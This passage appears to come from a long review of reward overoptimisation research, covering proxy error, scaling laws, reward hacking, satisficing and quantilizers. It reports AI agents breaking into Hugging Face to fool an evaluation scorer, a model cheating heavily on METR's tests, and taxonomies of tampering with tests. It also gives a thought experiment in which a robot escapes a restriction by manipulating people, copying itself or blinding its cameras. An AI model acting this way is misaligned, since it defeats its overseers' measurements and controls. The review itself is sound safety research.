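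The guaranteed gain can be tiny, and the theorem does not specify where to stop optimising. It also shows only that a suitable proxy exists. If a proxy's errors favour bad policies from the start, even slight optimisation makes things worse.

### One wrong state is enough

We can also measure a proxy's quality by how often it is wrong. Cross and colleagues, whose result on wrongly weighted attributes appeared earlier, suppose that training guarantees that the proxy rarely disagrees with true value, and that an agent of unlimited power then optimises the proxy. They call a proxy catastrophic if every process that concentrates on the states it scores highest drives expected true value down to that of the worst state.

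In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. The operators value letting both trains go straight at 0.9 and diverting only one at 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which train is diverted. Diverting both causes a crash, which has a value of 0. If a proxy matches the first three values but scores the crash at 1, an agent that maximises it will cause the crash, even though the proxy is wrong about only one of the four states.

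If every state is worth less than 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a catastrophic proxy exists whenever the permitted error rate allows even one state to have the wrong score. A network with 20 switches has 1,048,576 configurations, so an error rate of one in a million still allows one wrong score, and the operators would have to rule out even that rate.

Perfect states make guaranteed catastrophe harder. Suppose there are 1,000 states, of which 99 are perfect and the rest are not all worth the same. A catastrophic proxy must then be wrong about at least 100 states, because it has to underrate all 99 perfect states and overrate the worst one. But if the proxy's only error is to give the worst state a score of 1, that state ties with the perfect ones, and some optimisers will choose it. Cross and colleagues' definition does not count this as catastrophic because other optimisers would choose a perfect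 state.

In a continuous world, no permitted error rate above zero is low enough to rule out a catastrophic proxy. Such a proxy can match true value almost everywhere but have a spike at the worst state, so thin that a random check will almost never find it. A weak optimiser will probably miss the spike too, as with the rare faulty options in the best-of-N example, but a strong one will find it.

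A limit on the size of the error at every state would be enough. If the proxy is never off by more than 0.05, its top-scoring state is worth at most 0.1 less than the best one. But sampling cannot establish such a limit, because the error can always spike between the samples.

Cross and colleagues describe their spiked proxy as "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate how likely training is to produce a bad one, they consider a prior that favours simple functions, since trained networks seem to favour them too. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and the choice of language can make any particular proxy arbitrarily likely or unlikely under the prior.

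### Would almost any goal end in extinction?

In these models, true value can be very low without anyone dying. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine the stronger claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction. They call this Extinction-level Goodhart's Law and take no position on whether it is true. The weak version concerns only the limit of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, which may be impossible in practice. A quantitative version would also have to state how much optimisation is enough to cause extinction.

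They set out a representative argument for it:

1. Any attempt to specify our values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of fundamental physics.
2. A wrongly specified goal gives the agent a reason to disrupt its environment, since it can take apart almost anything for resources.
3. Enough disruption kills everyone, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings. People would also object, which gives the agent a reason to remove them first.
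4. Restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent fail by default.

To illustrate the last premise, Kovarik and colleagues imagine a powerful robot whose makers have drawn a chalk circle around it and told it to stay inside. The robot could promise a human control of the Earth in return for following its instructions, or build a second robot from its own parts. It could damage its cameras so it no longer sees the circle. Or it could discover something its makers had not foreseen, such as a sequence of words that manipulates people as reliably as certain strings of text manipulate language models.

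They then ask what a model would need in order to test this argument. Someone who claims that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves can't be proved right or wrong by a model in which it stands still. By the same reasoning, a useful model of extinction must meet several conditions:

- Concepts such as "human" and "harm" cannot be basic ingredients. A world in which the agent chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" fails.
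- The agent must be able to modify or dismantle almost everything. Most video games fail because their scenery is inert.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The agent must have at least one way around restrictions. For example, the world may contain other agents that react flexibly, or allow the agent to copy itself.
- The modellers must at least have tried to make the model accurate.

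A rigorous proof also requires that experts be able to work out the nearly optimal strategy for each goal, and each of the other conditions makes this harder. The real world meets all the other conditions but is far too complicated to solve. Simple decision problems can be solved, but they leave out most of what the argument is about.

The models discussed so far fail this test. In the factory with ten workers, maintenance is a number, and the controller can't take the workers apart. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the outcomes are abstract items with no people or objects in them. We can use such models to show how optimisation lowers true value, but not to settle whether it would kill everyone. For the same reason, a simple model in which nobody dies is no evidence against the claim that it would.

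Experiments have a different problem, because a direct test would require building the kind of agent that might cause extinction. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if it exists. This is a conjecture, since they do not prove that every adequate model is too hard to solve, and they allow that researchers might split the question into parts that simpler models could handle.

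Kovarik and colleagues also doubt that continual learning of people's preferences, which Marklund and colleagues propose as a remedy, would avoid the problem entirely. In this approach, the designer gives feedback while the agent acts, and the agent asks about outcomes it is unsure of. They regard such methods as promising but point out that the learning process can itself become a target of optimisation. A system that learns from human feedback indefinitely can be understood as maximising human approval over the long term.

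### Do capable systems maximise a fixed objective?

Nearly all of these arguments assume an agent that searches for whatever scores highest on a fixed measure. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* that designers should not build such agents and that realistic minds do not work that way.

Turner criticises a design in which one component proposes plans, another evaluates them, and the system seeks the highest evaluation. He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One child cares about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, so has a reason to deceive her. The other cares about working hard and gains nothing from a plan that only fools her.

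Turner argues that a better evaluator does not solve the problem. Suppose people with enhanced abilities spend 5,000 years estimating how many diamonds a plan would produce. Some long sequence of actions would still impair their thinking and make them report an enormous number, and a search through all possible plans would find it. One commenter replied that he would spend the first 4,999 years improving his own mind and his AI assistants, and would refuse to look at the plan if he still felt unsafe. Turner answered that the search would defeat any evaluation procedure that was not perfectly robust.

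Turner's alternative is an agent that cares about diamonds rather than about evaluations of diamond plans. Such an agent would think about how to plan as well as what to do. It could foresee that an exhaustive search would produce a plan that it overrates and that yields few diamonds, so it would avoid such a search. Turner says he usually considers at most three plans at a time.

One commenter objected that planning may be too useful to give up, in which case somebody has to find out how to do it safely. Turner replied that he objects to particular designs, not to planning itself. Another commenter expected systems that maximise to defeat those that don't in a fair competition. Turner expected the opposite, because a maximiser wastes effort defending its own evaluations against the plans it searches for. Neither of them offered evidence about real systems, and the answer may depend on the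 task. Exhaustive search helps if the evaluator is accurate, as in a game with exact rules, but not if the evaluator is easy to fool.

The same commenter pointed out that an agent that rules out most plans still chooses the one it rates best among the rest, and that plan may be bad. People already choose plans this way, and they regularly join cults or invent destructive ideologies. An AI system as competent as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, perhaps among more dangerous ideas. Turner conceded that dangerous thoughts may be more common than he had assumed, but maintained that an agent that tries to avoid such errors will make fewer of them than one that seeks them out.

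This seems right as a comparison, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Considering just three plans is safe only if the process that generated them did not itself select hard for high scores. The agent must also have the right values, and Turner accepts that the kind of agent he prefers would kill people if it had bad ones.

Another commenter claimed that real planners never choose the single best option, because estimates about the distant future are too uncertain. They do something closer to a *softmax*, which gives every option some probability but favours those with higher scores. Someone replied that this changes little when the difference in scores is large. If staying switched on scores 10 points more than shutting down, and each point multiplies an option's probability by e, the agent shuts down about once in 22,000 times. The commenter also argued that uncertainty leads all planners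 to seek influence over the future, whatever their exact goals, so small errors in an objective stop mattering, which he considered good news. But an agent that gathers power whatever its goal is close to the danger described in Kovarik and colleagues' second and third premises.

Current systems only loosely fit the assumption that an agent explicitly optimises a consequentialist objective. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually train a system by reinforcement learning, stop early and deploy it without further changes. Such a system does not explicitly optimise an objective of this kind when people use it, though it may behave as if it did. Even if developers avoid building an agent that seeks high evaluations, training still selects for them. A developer who trains a thousand versions and keeps the one with the best evaluation performs best-of-N selection on the evaluator's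 mistakes, even if none of the versions was trying to score well.

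## What experiments on trained models show

In the examples so far, the true value of every option was known. Nobody knows the true value of a language model's responses, and it would be expensive to ask people to judge enough of them to trace how quality changes under optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges.

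### A large model in place of people

Their *gold model* was an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The researchers defined its score as the true value of a response and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. They kept a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-N selection in some experiments and reinforcement learning in others.

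The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, Gao and colleagues fitted two formulas to the gold score:

- best-of-N selection: d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gold scores are scaled so that zero is the base policy's average and one unit is one standard deviation. Multiplied out, the best-of-N formula is α · √KL − β · KL. The benefit grows with the square root of the divergence and the damage with the divergence itself, so the damage eventually exceeds the benefit, however small β is.

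The table shows this for two invented proxies, both with α = 1.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score if β = 0.2 | Gold score if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 0.50 | 2.47 |

With β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at about 1,400 draws. Halving β to 0.1 doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs, so best-of-N selection would need about 200 billion draws to reach it. If the formulas hold at divergences that large, the gold score falls back to the base policy's level at 4 times the peak's divergence under best-of-N selection and at about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning.

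Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the gold score well for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right for very small d, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but they found no formula that fitted better.

### What changes the curve

Larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold score began to fall. β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, so the researchers could predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size.

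More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed one that relates the number of comparisons to a safe divergence.

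The size of the policy made little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better position than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This seems to conflict with the argument that a more capable optimiser is more dangerous, but the experiment compared only two sizes, and a larger policy does not necessarily search harder. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may just be a better model of the human demonstrations it began from.

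They also found that KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-N selection to achieve the same improvement or do the same damage. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

The reinforcement-learning formula suggests one way to delay the fall. Suppose developers collect new labels and train a fresh reward model k times along the way, so that each round covers a distance of only d/k. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold score is

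k · (d/k) · (α − β · log(d/k)) = d · (α − β · log d) + β · d · log k.

The last term is the gain from refreshing the reward model. This gain cannot grow indefinitely, because the formula does not hold over very short distances. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to extremal failure, since optimisation makes the responses less and less like those the proxy was trained on. They interpret the smaller β of larger proxies as a sign of greater robustness. Ordinary noise explains why the gold score climbs more slowly than the proxy score even at the start.

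Normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall, but either extremal failure or heavy-tailed error could. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems showed that heavy-tailed error can produce a rise and a fall even when it is independent of true value. The extremal explanation is plausible, but the shape of the curves alone does not establish it.

The experiment also leaves out errors in people's labels. A real reward model can differ from the labels people give, and those labels can differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The experiment cannot detect this kind of failure, because it uses the gold model's score as the standard of success. The proxy and gold models may also share mistakes, in which case both will give high scores to responses that people would reject.

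### Accurate judges that train worse policies

A *generative* reward model is a language model that reads two responses and writes down which is better, sometimes after reasoning about them, rather than outputting only a number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether the most accurate of these models are also the best to optimise against.

In experiments on creative writing, a gold evaluator with 32 billion parameters learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair had received more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled further pairs to train smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and at every size they agreed with the gold evaluator more often than those that gave a verdict immediately.

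Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies. In each round, the policy wrote two stories for the same prompt, a judge picked one, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like the one picked. The gold evaluator compared stories from different stages of training, and these comparisons gave each stage an Elo rating, like those used in chess.

The ranking of the judges mostly reversed. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the judge that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak rating, though the difference was statistically clear in only five. One policy, trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, rose to a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the final version would lose to the peak version about 85% of the time. At the same stage of training, a policy whose judge had received no special training was rated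 542.

More training could also make a judge less useful for training a policy. A reasoning judge produced a better policy when its accuracy was 79.2% than it did after more training, when its accuracy was 82.3%. These accuracies were measured on stories that people wrote, but during policy training the judge compares stories that the policy writes, which change as the policy learns. High accuracy inside the supported region is therefore weak evidence about what happens outside it.

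The experiment does not establish that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods. The gold evaluator also answers immediately and comes from the same family of models, so it may favour the same kinds of story as the judges that did well. When a different model compared the peak stories, it picked those from the immediate judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, about what chance would give.

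No people rated the stories, and there is reason to doubt that human raters would have agreed with the gold evaluator. In one run with an immediate judge, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its peak began with the same line.

In these runs, the effect of policy size also seems to depend on the judge, which complicates the earlier result. With 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 of its training and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best at the end of the run, about step 460. A larger policy may therefore start exploiting a judge's weaknesses sooner. With immediate judges, however, larger policies simply reached higher ratings.

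### Tests with exact answers

Experiments on computer programs don't need a gold model, because researchers can run the programs and see whether they work. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) used 60 tasks, each of which was to reproduce a hidden program made of four simple arithmetic steps. A candidate's true value was the fraction of eight test inputs for which it gave the right output. The proxy was a learned verifier, a simple statistical model that scored a program from its length and the steps it contained, without running it. For each task, the verifier learned from 1,000 random programs with known results.

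Randomly chosen programs had an average true value of 0.08. Selecting programs by running them raised this steadily, to 0.83 at N = 2,048. When the learned verifier selected the programs, true value peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048, even though the verifier's score kept rising. This curve has the same shape as Gao and colleagues', but here there is no doubt about what counts as true value.

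But the fall did not appear in a larger test. Reddy and Karmakar repeated the experiment with about 10 billion possible programs instead of about 46,000, used 120 tasks, and fixed their criteria for success in advance. Under the simple verifier, true value levelled off, at 0.19 for N = 256 and 0.18 for N = 4,096, a difference that could easily be chance. Under a stronger verifier, it was still rising at N = 4,096, where it reached 0.36. As N grew, both verifiers missed more of the gain available from selecting programs by running them, but true value did not clearly fall under either.

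Language-model judges showed a similar pattern on real programming problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote at least 32 solutions to each of 60 problems, and a judge chose among them without running them. A weak judge (also Haiku 4.5) did 84% as well as selection by running the tests when it chose between 2 solutions, but only 73% as well when it chose among 32. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 86% to 82%, but this decline was not statistically significant. Choosing among 32 solutions is a very small search, so these results are weak evidence about heavy optimisation.

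The same data contain examples of the rare faulty options from the earlier calculation. On 13% of the problems where solutions differed in quality, the weak judge gave a score of 0.8 or more to at least one of the 32 solutions whose true value was 0.2 or less. Nobody had asked the model to deceive the judge. When Reddy and Karmakar did ask a model for subtly wrong code, most of what it wrote was correct.

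A proxy's correlation with true value was a poor guide to how well it would withstand selection. If the proxy score and true value are jointly normal with correlation ρ, selecting by the proxy gains ρ times as much as selecting by true value. In the larger test, the simple verifier had a correlation of about 0.5 but achieved only 0.32 of the gain from selecting by true value. Language-model judges had a correlation of about 0.12 with the test results but achieved 0.74 of that gain when choosing among 32 solutions. Although they predicted scores poorly overall, they were good at ranking a working program first.

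Labelling the options that the proxy selected improved it more per label than labelling random ones, at least in the artificial tasks. In the first experiment, 150 labels on selected programs improved the verifier more than 1,500 on random programs, and the advantage was again about ten to one in the larger test. The advantage disappeared on real code with a very weak verifier, perhaps because its selections were too poor to be informative.

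Reddy and Karmakar also report a reinforcement-learning run in which the reward from running the programs fell by 90% while a fixed reward model's score climbed. That loss is much larger than the one selection produced in their bigger experiment. Reinforcement learning can keep moving the policy towards a mistake it has found, whereas best-of-N selection must find the mistake again in every batch.

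### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a deliberately superficial proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. During training, the average proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. On 320 questions from 16 tasks that the model had not seen, accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072.

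Most of this fall came from responses that lacked a properly formatted answer. The model had to put its answer on the last line, but the experiment cut every response off at 256 tokens, the short pieces of text a language model produces one at a time. The proxy continued to reward extra length beyond that limit. Responses grew until they reached it, and the share with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. Among the 35 or so questions the trained model answered, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training. That sample is too small to show an improvement, but it gives no sign that the model became worse at law. Sahoo and Shenk did not test the model with a longer limit, so we cannot tell whether it learned to avoid answering or was cut off before it could answer.

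Unlike a learned reward model, the proxy also contained no information about correctness, and accuracy was at chance before training, so there was little true value to gain. At three early checkpoints, accuracy only fell. The experiment clearly shows a policy exploiting a bad measure, but not how long a good measure remains useful. It also used a single training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

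A check on overoptimisation has to measure something that the proxy does not already reward. Sahoo and Shenk designed a separate score to detect responses that merely looked lawyerly, but it depended mostly on length, which the proxy also rewarded. Once the responses filled the available space, nearly all of them scored almost the same, so the score was useless as a detector.

### How bad the losses were

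All these experiments concern premise 4, that errors in the proxy come to dominate the top scores, and they support it for some proxies at some levels of optimisation pressure. They provide little evidence about premise 5, that some of the winning options are disastrous. The legal model became useless, but leaving questions unanswered is not dangerous. In the small programming test, the programs chosen at N = 2,048 were still slightly better than random ones.

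The tasks limit how bad the result can be. A program can do no worse than fail every test, and a dull story does little harm. The modest losses are therefore no evidence that optimisation would do as little harm in a system that controlled something important.

### Frontier systems and their scorers

Gao and colleagues' models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, but current systems can write and run code, which sometimes lets them influence how a test scores them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on models that exploit flaws in their reward. It distinguishes padding an answer with features that score well, faking the reasoning behind it, exploiting a judge's biases, and tampering with the tests or logs that the score depends on.

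Wang and colleagues propose that any reward compresses many things people care about into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same score. Strong optimisation then leads a model to the easier way of getting that score. They expect models to move from padding towards tampering as they become more capable. Their explanation connects many separate findings, but it is a hypothesis, and the progression they expect is not a measured trend.

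OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how an evaluation's scorer worked so that they could get it to accept their cheats, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

Cheating has also made it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release to estimate its *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

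METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard software for running agents. METR usually counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting these attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them removed much of the evidence on long tasks and, as R&D World reports, gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

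The true figure could lie above the lowest estimate, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. An evaluator who trusted the score without checking how the model earned it would get the highest estimate. These results are strong evidence that a frontier model's score can differ greatly from the ability it is supposed to measure. METR tested a finished model and did not vary how hard OpenAI had optimised it, so the results do not add a point to Gao and colleagues' curve. Finding out whether more training produced more cheating would require running the same tests on versions of the model from different stages of its training.

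## Choosing a good option at random instead of the best one

If the highest scores are the most likely to be mistakes, a system could use *satisficing* instead, which means accepting any option whose score reaches a set threshold. The owner of the bottle factory might ask for a plan that yields at least 95,000 bottles a month. Many familiar plans do that, and the controller has no reason to prefer 400,000 bottles to 95,000.

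It has no reason to avoid 400,000 bottles either. The plan to mortgage the building to pay for sand passes along with the familiar plans, because a threshold excludes only low scores. The outcome depends on how the controller chooses among the plans that pass, which the definition of satisficing doesn't specify. The controller will ruin the owner if it finds the most productive plan and then checks that it yields at least 95,000 bottles. It will probably stay in the supported region if it instead makes small changes to last month's plan until one passes.

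The designer could fill this gap by having the system draw options at random from a familiar distribution and accept the first one that passes. The result then depends heavily on the threshold. In the earlier example, 1 option in 1,000 is faulty, scoring 100 but worth −10. With a threshold of 2, about 4% of accepted options are faulty and the expected true value is 1.9. With a threshold of 3, 43% are faulty and the expected true value is −2.4. With a threshold of 4, 97% are faulty and the expected true value is −9.6. This happens because raising the threshold excludes more of the correct options but none of the faulty ones. A designer who doesn't know how rare the passing options are can't tell whether a threshold is safe.

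### Can a satisficer become a maximiser?

Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer able to change its own code may not remain one. His satisficer accepts any strategy whose expected score reaches a target. A maximiser with the same abilities would achieve at least as high an expected score, unless others punished it for being a maximiser. So if the satisficer has a strategy that meets the target, rewriting itself as a maximiser would meet it too, and would be easier when the strategy is complicated and the rewriting is simple. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers have found a very good way to forbid them from becoming maximisers.

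The argument shows that rewriting itself as a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer, but not that the satisficer would choose this over other acceptable options. One reader gave an example where rewriting itself is the only way for the satisficer to meet its target. A satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and then 10 if it turns down the 9. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects 8.5 and misses its target. A maximiser would wait for the 10, so it expects exactly 9.

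A satisficer that commits to a whole strategy before the toss can plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting anything. It then plays this game as a maximiser would, but the two still differ when several strategies meet the target.

Another reader proposed putting the limit inside the objective, so that paperclips beyond the ninth add no value. Armstrong replied that such an agent is a maximiser with a bounded objective, and they agreed that their disagreement was mostly about words. But the two designs behave differently. The bounded maximiser can never be completely certain that it has nine paperclips, so it may keep counting them. Armstrong's satisficer stops once its expected score is high enough, but it will accept absurd gambles, such as a 1 in 10^100 chance of getting 10^101 paperclips. The expected value of that gamble is ten paperclips, which meets the target.

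A satisficer might also build a second system to gather resources for it, without changing its own code. The second system may be a maximiser, and it may keep gathering resources after the satisficer has what it needs. The threshold applies only to the satisficer's own score, so it doesn't limit the second system.

### Aiming at a target instead of above it

A satisficer accepts the extreme plan because its goal is to get *at least* some amount. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) introduced a series of designs in which the system instead aims for some quantity to equal a set value on average. Such a system would reject a plan for 400,000 bottles because it overshoots the target.

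*Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) explains the method with an AI butler that shops for apples. The market sells packs of three, and the butler can buy one or two. It always reaches the market if it walks, but the bus gets there in time only two times out of three. The household wants an average of 2.5 apples per trip, which the butler can achieve in two ways. It can walk and buy one pack with probability 5/6, and otherwise stay at home. Or it can take the bus and, if it arrives in time, aim for an average of 3.75 apples by buying one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs otherwise.

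At each step, the algorithm calculates the lowest and highest averages still achievable, picks actions compatible with the target, and passes an adjusted target to the next step. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove that this hits the target exactly if the system's model of the world is accurate and the target was achievable at the start.

However, an average can hide extremes. A system asked to restore the global temperature to its pre-industrial level could meet the target on average by tossing a weighted coin to choose between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The target alone doesn't rule this out, so their algorithm looks for intermediate actions.

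*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. For example, an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each defines the acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and money spent. The system never adds these quantities into a single score. There are usually many policies that meet the instruction, so the designers can use further criteria to choose a cautious one.

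Those criteria have to provide most of the protection, because the guarantee covers only the measured quantities. A butler that steals ten apples satisfies the fruit instruction as well as one that pays for them. But if the system searched hard for the policy with the best caution score, that score would become a new proxy objective with its own errors.

### The quantilizer

A different approach is to limit how much likelier each option can become. MIRI's *New paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises the 2016 paper in which Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*. It works as follows:

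1. Choose a base distribution over options, for example by weighting each action by how likely a person is to take it.
2. Rank the options by proxy score.
3. Starting from the top, keep options until together they have a probability of q under the base distribution. If the last option would exceed q, keep only part of its probability.
4. Draw one of the kept options at random, in proportion to its base probability.

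At q = 0.1, the system picks at random from the top 10% of what a person might do. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring option in the base distribution.

The quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the base probability and rescales it to total 1, which multiplies the probability of each fully kept option by 1/q. Every other option's probability is multiplied by less than 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every option a, where P(a) is its base probability and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer.

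Now let c(a) be the *hidden cost* of an option, meaning any harm that its score omits, and assume that this is never negative. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · (expected hidden cost under the base distribution).

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The bound holds even if the designers don't know what the hidden costs are or which options have them.

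No other method gets a higher expected score while offering the same guarantee. A hidden cost could fall entirely on one option, so a method can keep expected cost within 1/q times the base level for every possible cost only if it never raises any option's probability above 1/q times its base level. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under that limit by raising the highest-scoring options to the limit and dropping the rest.

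### The guarantee in the 1-in-1,000 example

For any q above 0.001, the quantilizer keeps all the faulty options, since they have the highest scores, and fills the rest of its quota with the best correct ones. If m(q) is the average value of those correct options, expected true value is

(1 − 0.001/q) · m(q) − 10 · (0.001/q).

| q | Faulty share of choices | Average value of the correct options kept | Expected hidden cost | Expected true value |
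|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.76 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.03 | 3.3% | 2.28 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.70 | 11 | 1.4 |
| 0.003 | 33% | 3.17 | 37 | −1.2 |
| 0.001 | 100% | none kept | 110 | −10 |

The hidden cost here is the gap between score and true value, which is 110 for a faulty option and zero for the others. The gap averages 0.11 under the base distribution, and each later figure in that column is exactly 0.11/q. The quantilizer does as badly as its guarantee permits because it keeps every faulty option.

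The best result, 1.9 at a q of about 0.03, beats the 1.7 of best-of-N selection at N = 30, even though both methods can raise an option's probability by a factor of at most about 30. Best-of-N selection sometimes picks middling options. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* still recommends best-of-N as a simpler method that is almost as good.

The guarantee offers little protection when the average hidden harm under the base distribution is already high. If each faulty option were worth −1,000 instead of −10, a single draw from the base distribution would be worth −1 on average, and quantilizing at q = 0.1 would average −8.3. Imitating the base distribution would then be better than quantilizing at 0.1, and doing nothing would be better still if it were worth zero.

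In the example, discarding the very top of the ranking as well works perfectly. A system that threw away the top 0.1% and chose at random from the next 0.9% would have an expected true value of 2.7. But a designer who knows only the average hidden cost has no reason to think it lies at the very top, and if it lies just below the cut, discarding the top makes the result worse. An answer to *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* notes that the cut can be the best choice if the designer assumes that the proxy gets worse faster than it does in Taylor's analysis.

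*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to an agent that sees false rewards in some states. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. Suppose true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 1 state in 10,000 shows a false reward. With a threshold of 0.99, about 1% of states qualify and at most about 1% of those show a false reward, so the agent's expected reward is at least 0.98. A maximiser could settle permanently in a state with a false reward. The method assumes that the agent can safely visit every state once, which would be a bad assumption for an agent running a power station.

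### When quantilizing is the best choice

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the score may omit harms but not benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked what happens when it can omit both. He writes true value as the proxy score plus a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k across human demonstrations, because people may forget to mention something in the objective but mostly take care of it when they do the task themselves.

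If the hidden part can be very bad but never very good, the quantilizer has the best guarantee. If there are no hidden benefits, its expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/q. The designer has to pick q, and moving from imitation (q = 1) to q = 0.1 improves the guarantee only if it raises the expected score by more than 9k. Imitation is the better choice when the proxy gives similar scores to everything people do.

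Large hidden benefits break the guarantee because they can cancel out harms in the average. Suppose 1% of ordinary options have a hidden cost of 1,000 and another 1% have a hidden benefit of 1,000. The hidden costs and benefits average to zero, so the demonstrations look safe. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that keeps the harmful options and drops the beneficial ones loses 20 on average. In the factory, a shift spent inspecting the furnaces lowers the bottle count but may prevent an explosion. Plans that include inspections rank low, so the quantilizer drops them.

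Carey proves that if hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If benefits are unlimited but no option has a hidden harm greater than c, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation. Suppose the highest score is 10, the average score is 3 and k is 1. Imitation then guarantees 2, while optimisation guarantees 5 if c is 5, but only −10 if c is 20.

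Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a proxy that a system could exploit:

- In Mountain Car, the true goal is to drive a car out of a valley quickly, and the proxy rewards being far to the right. The optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel far without falling, and the proxy rewards leaning forward. The optimiser leaned forward and fell over.
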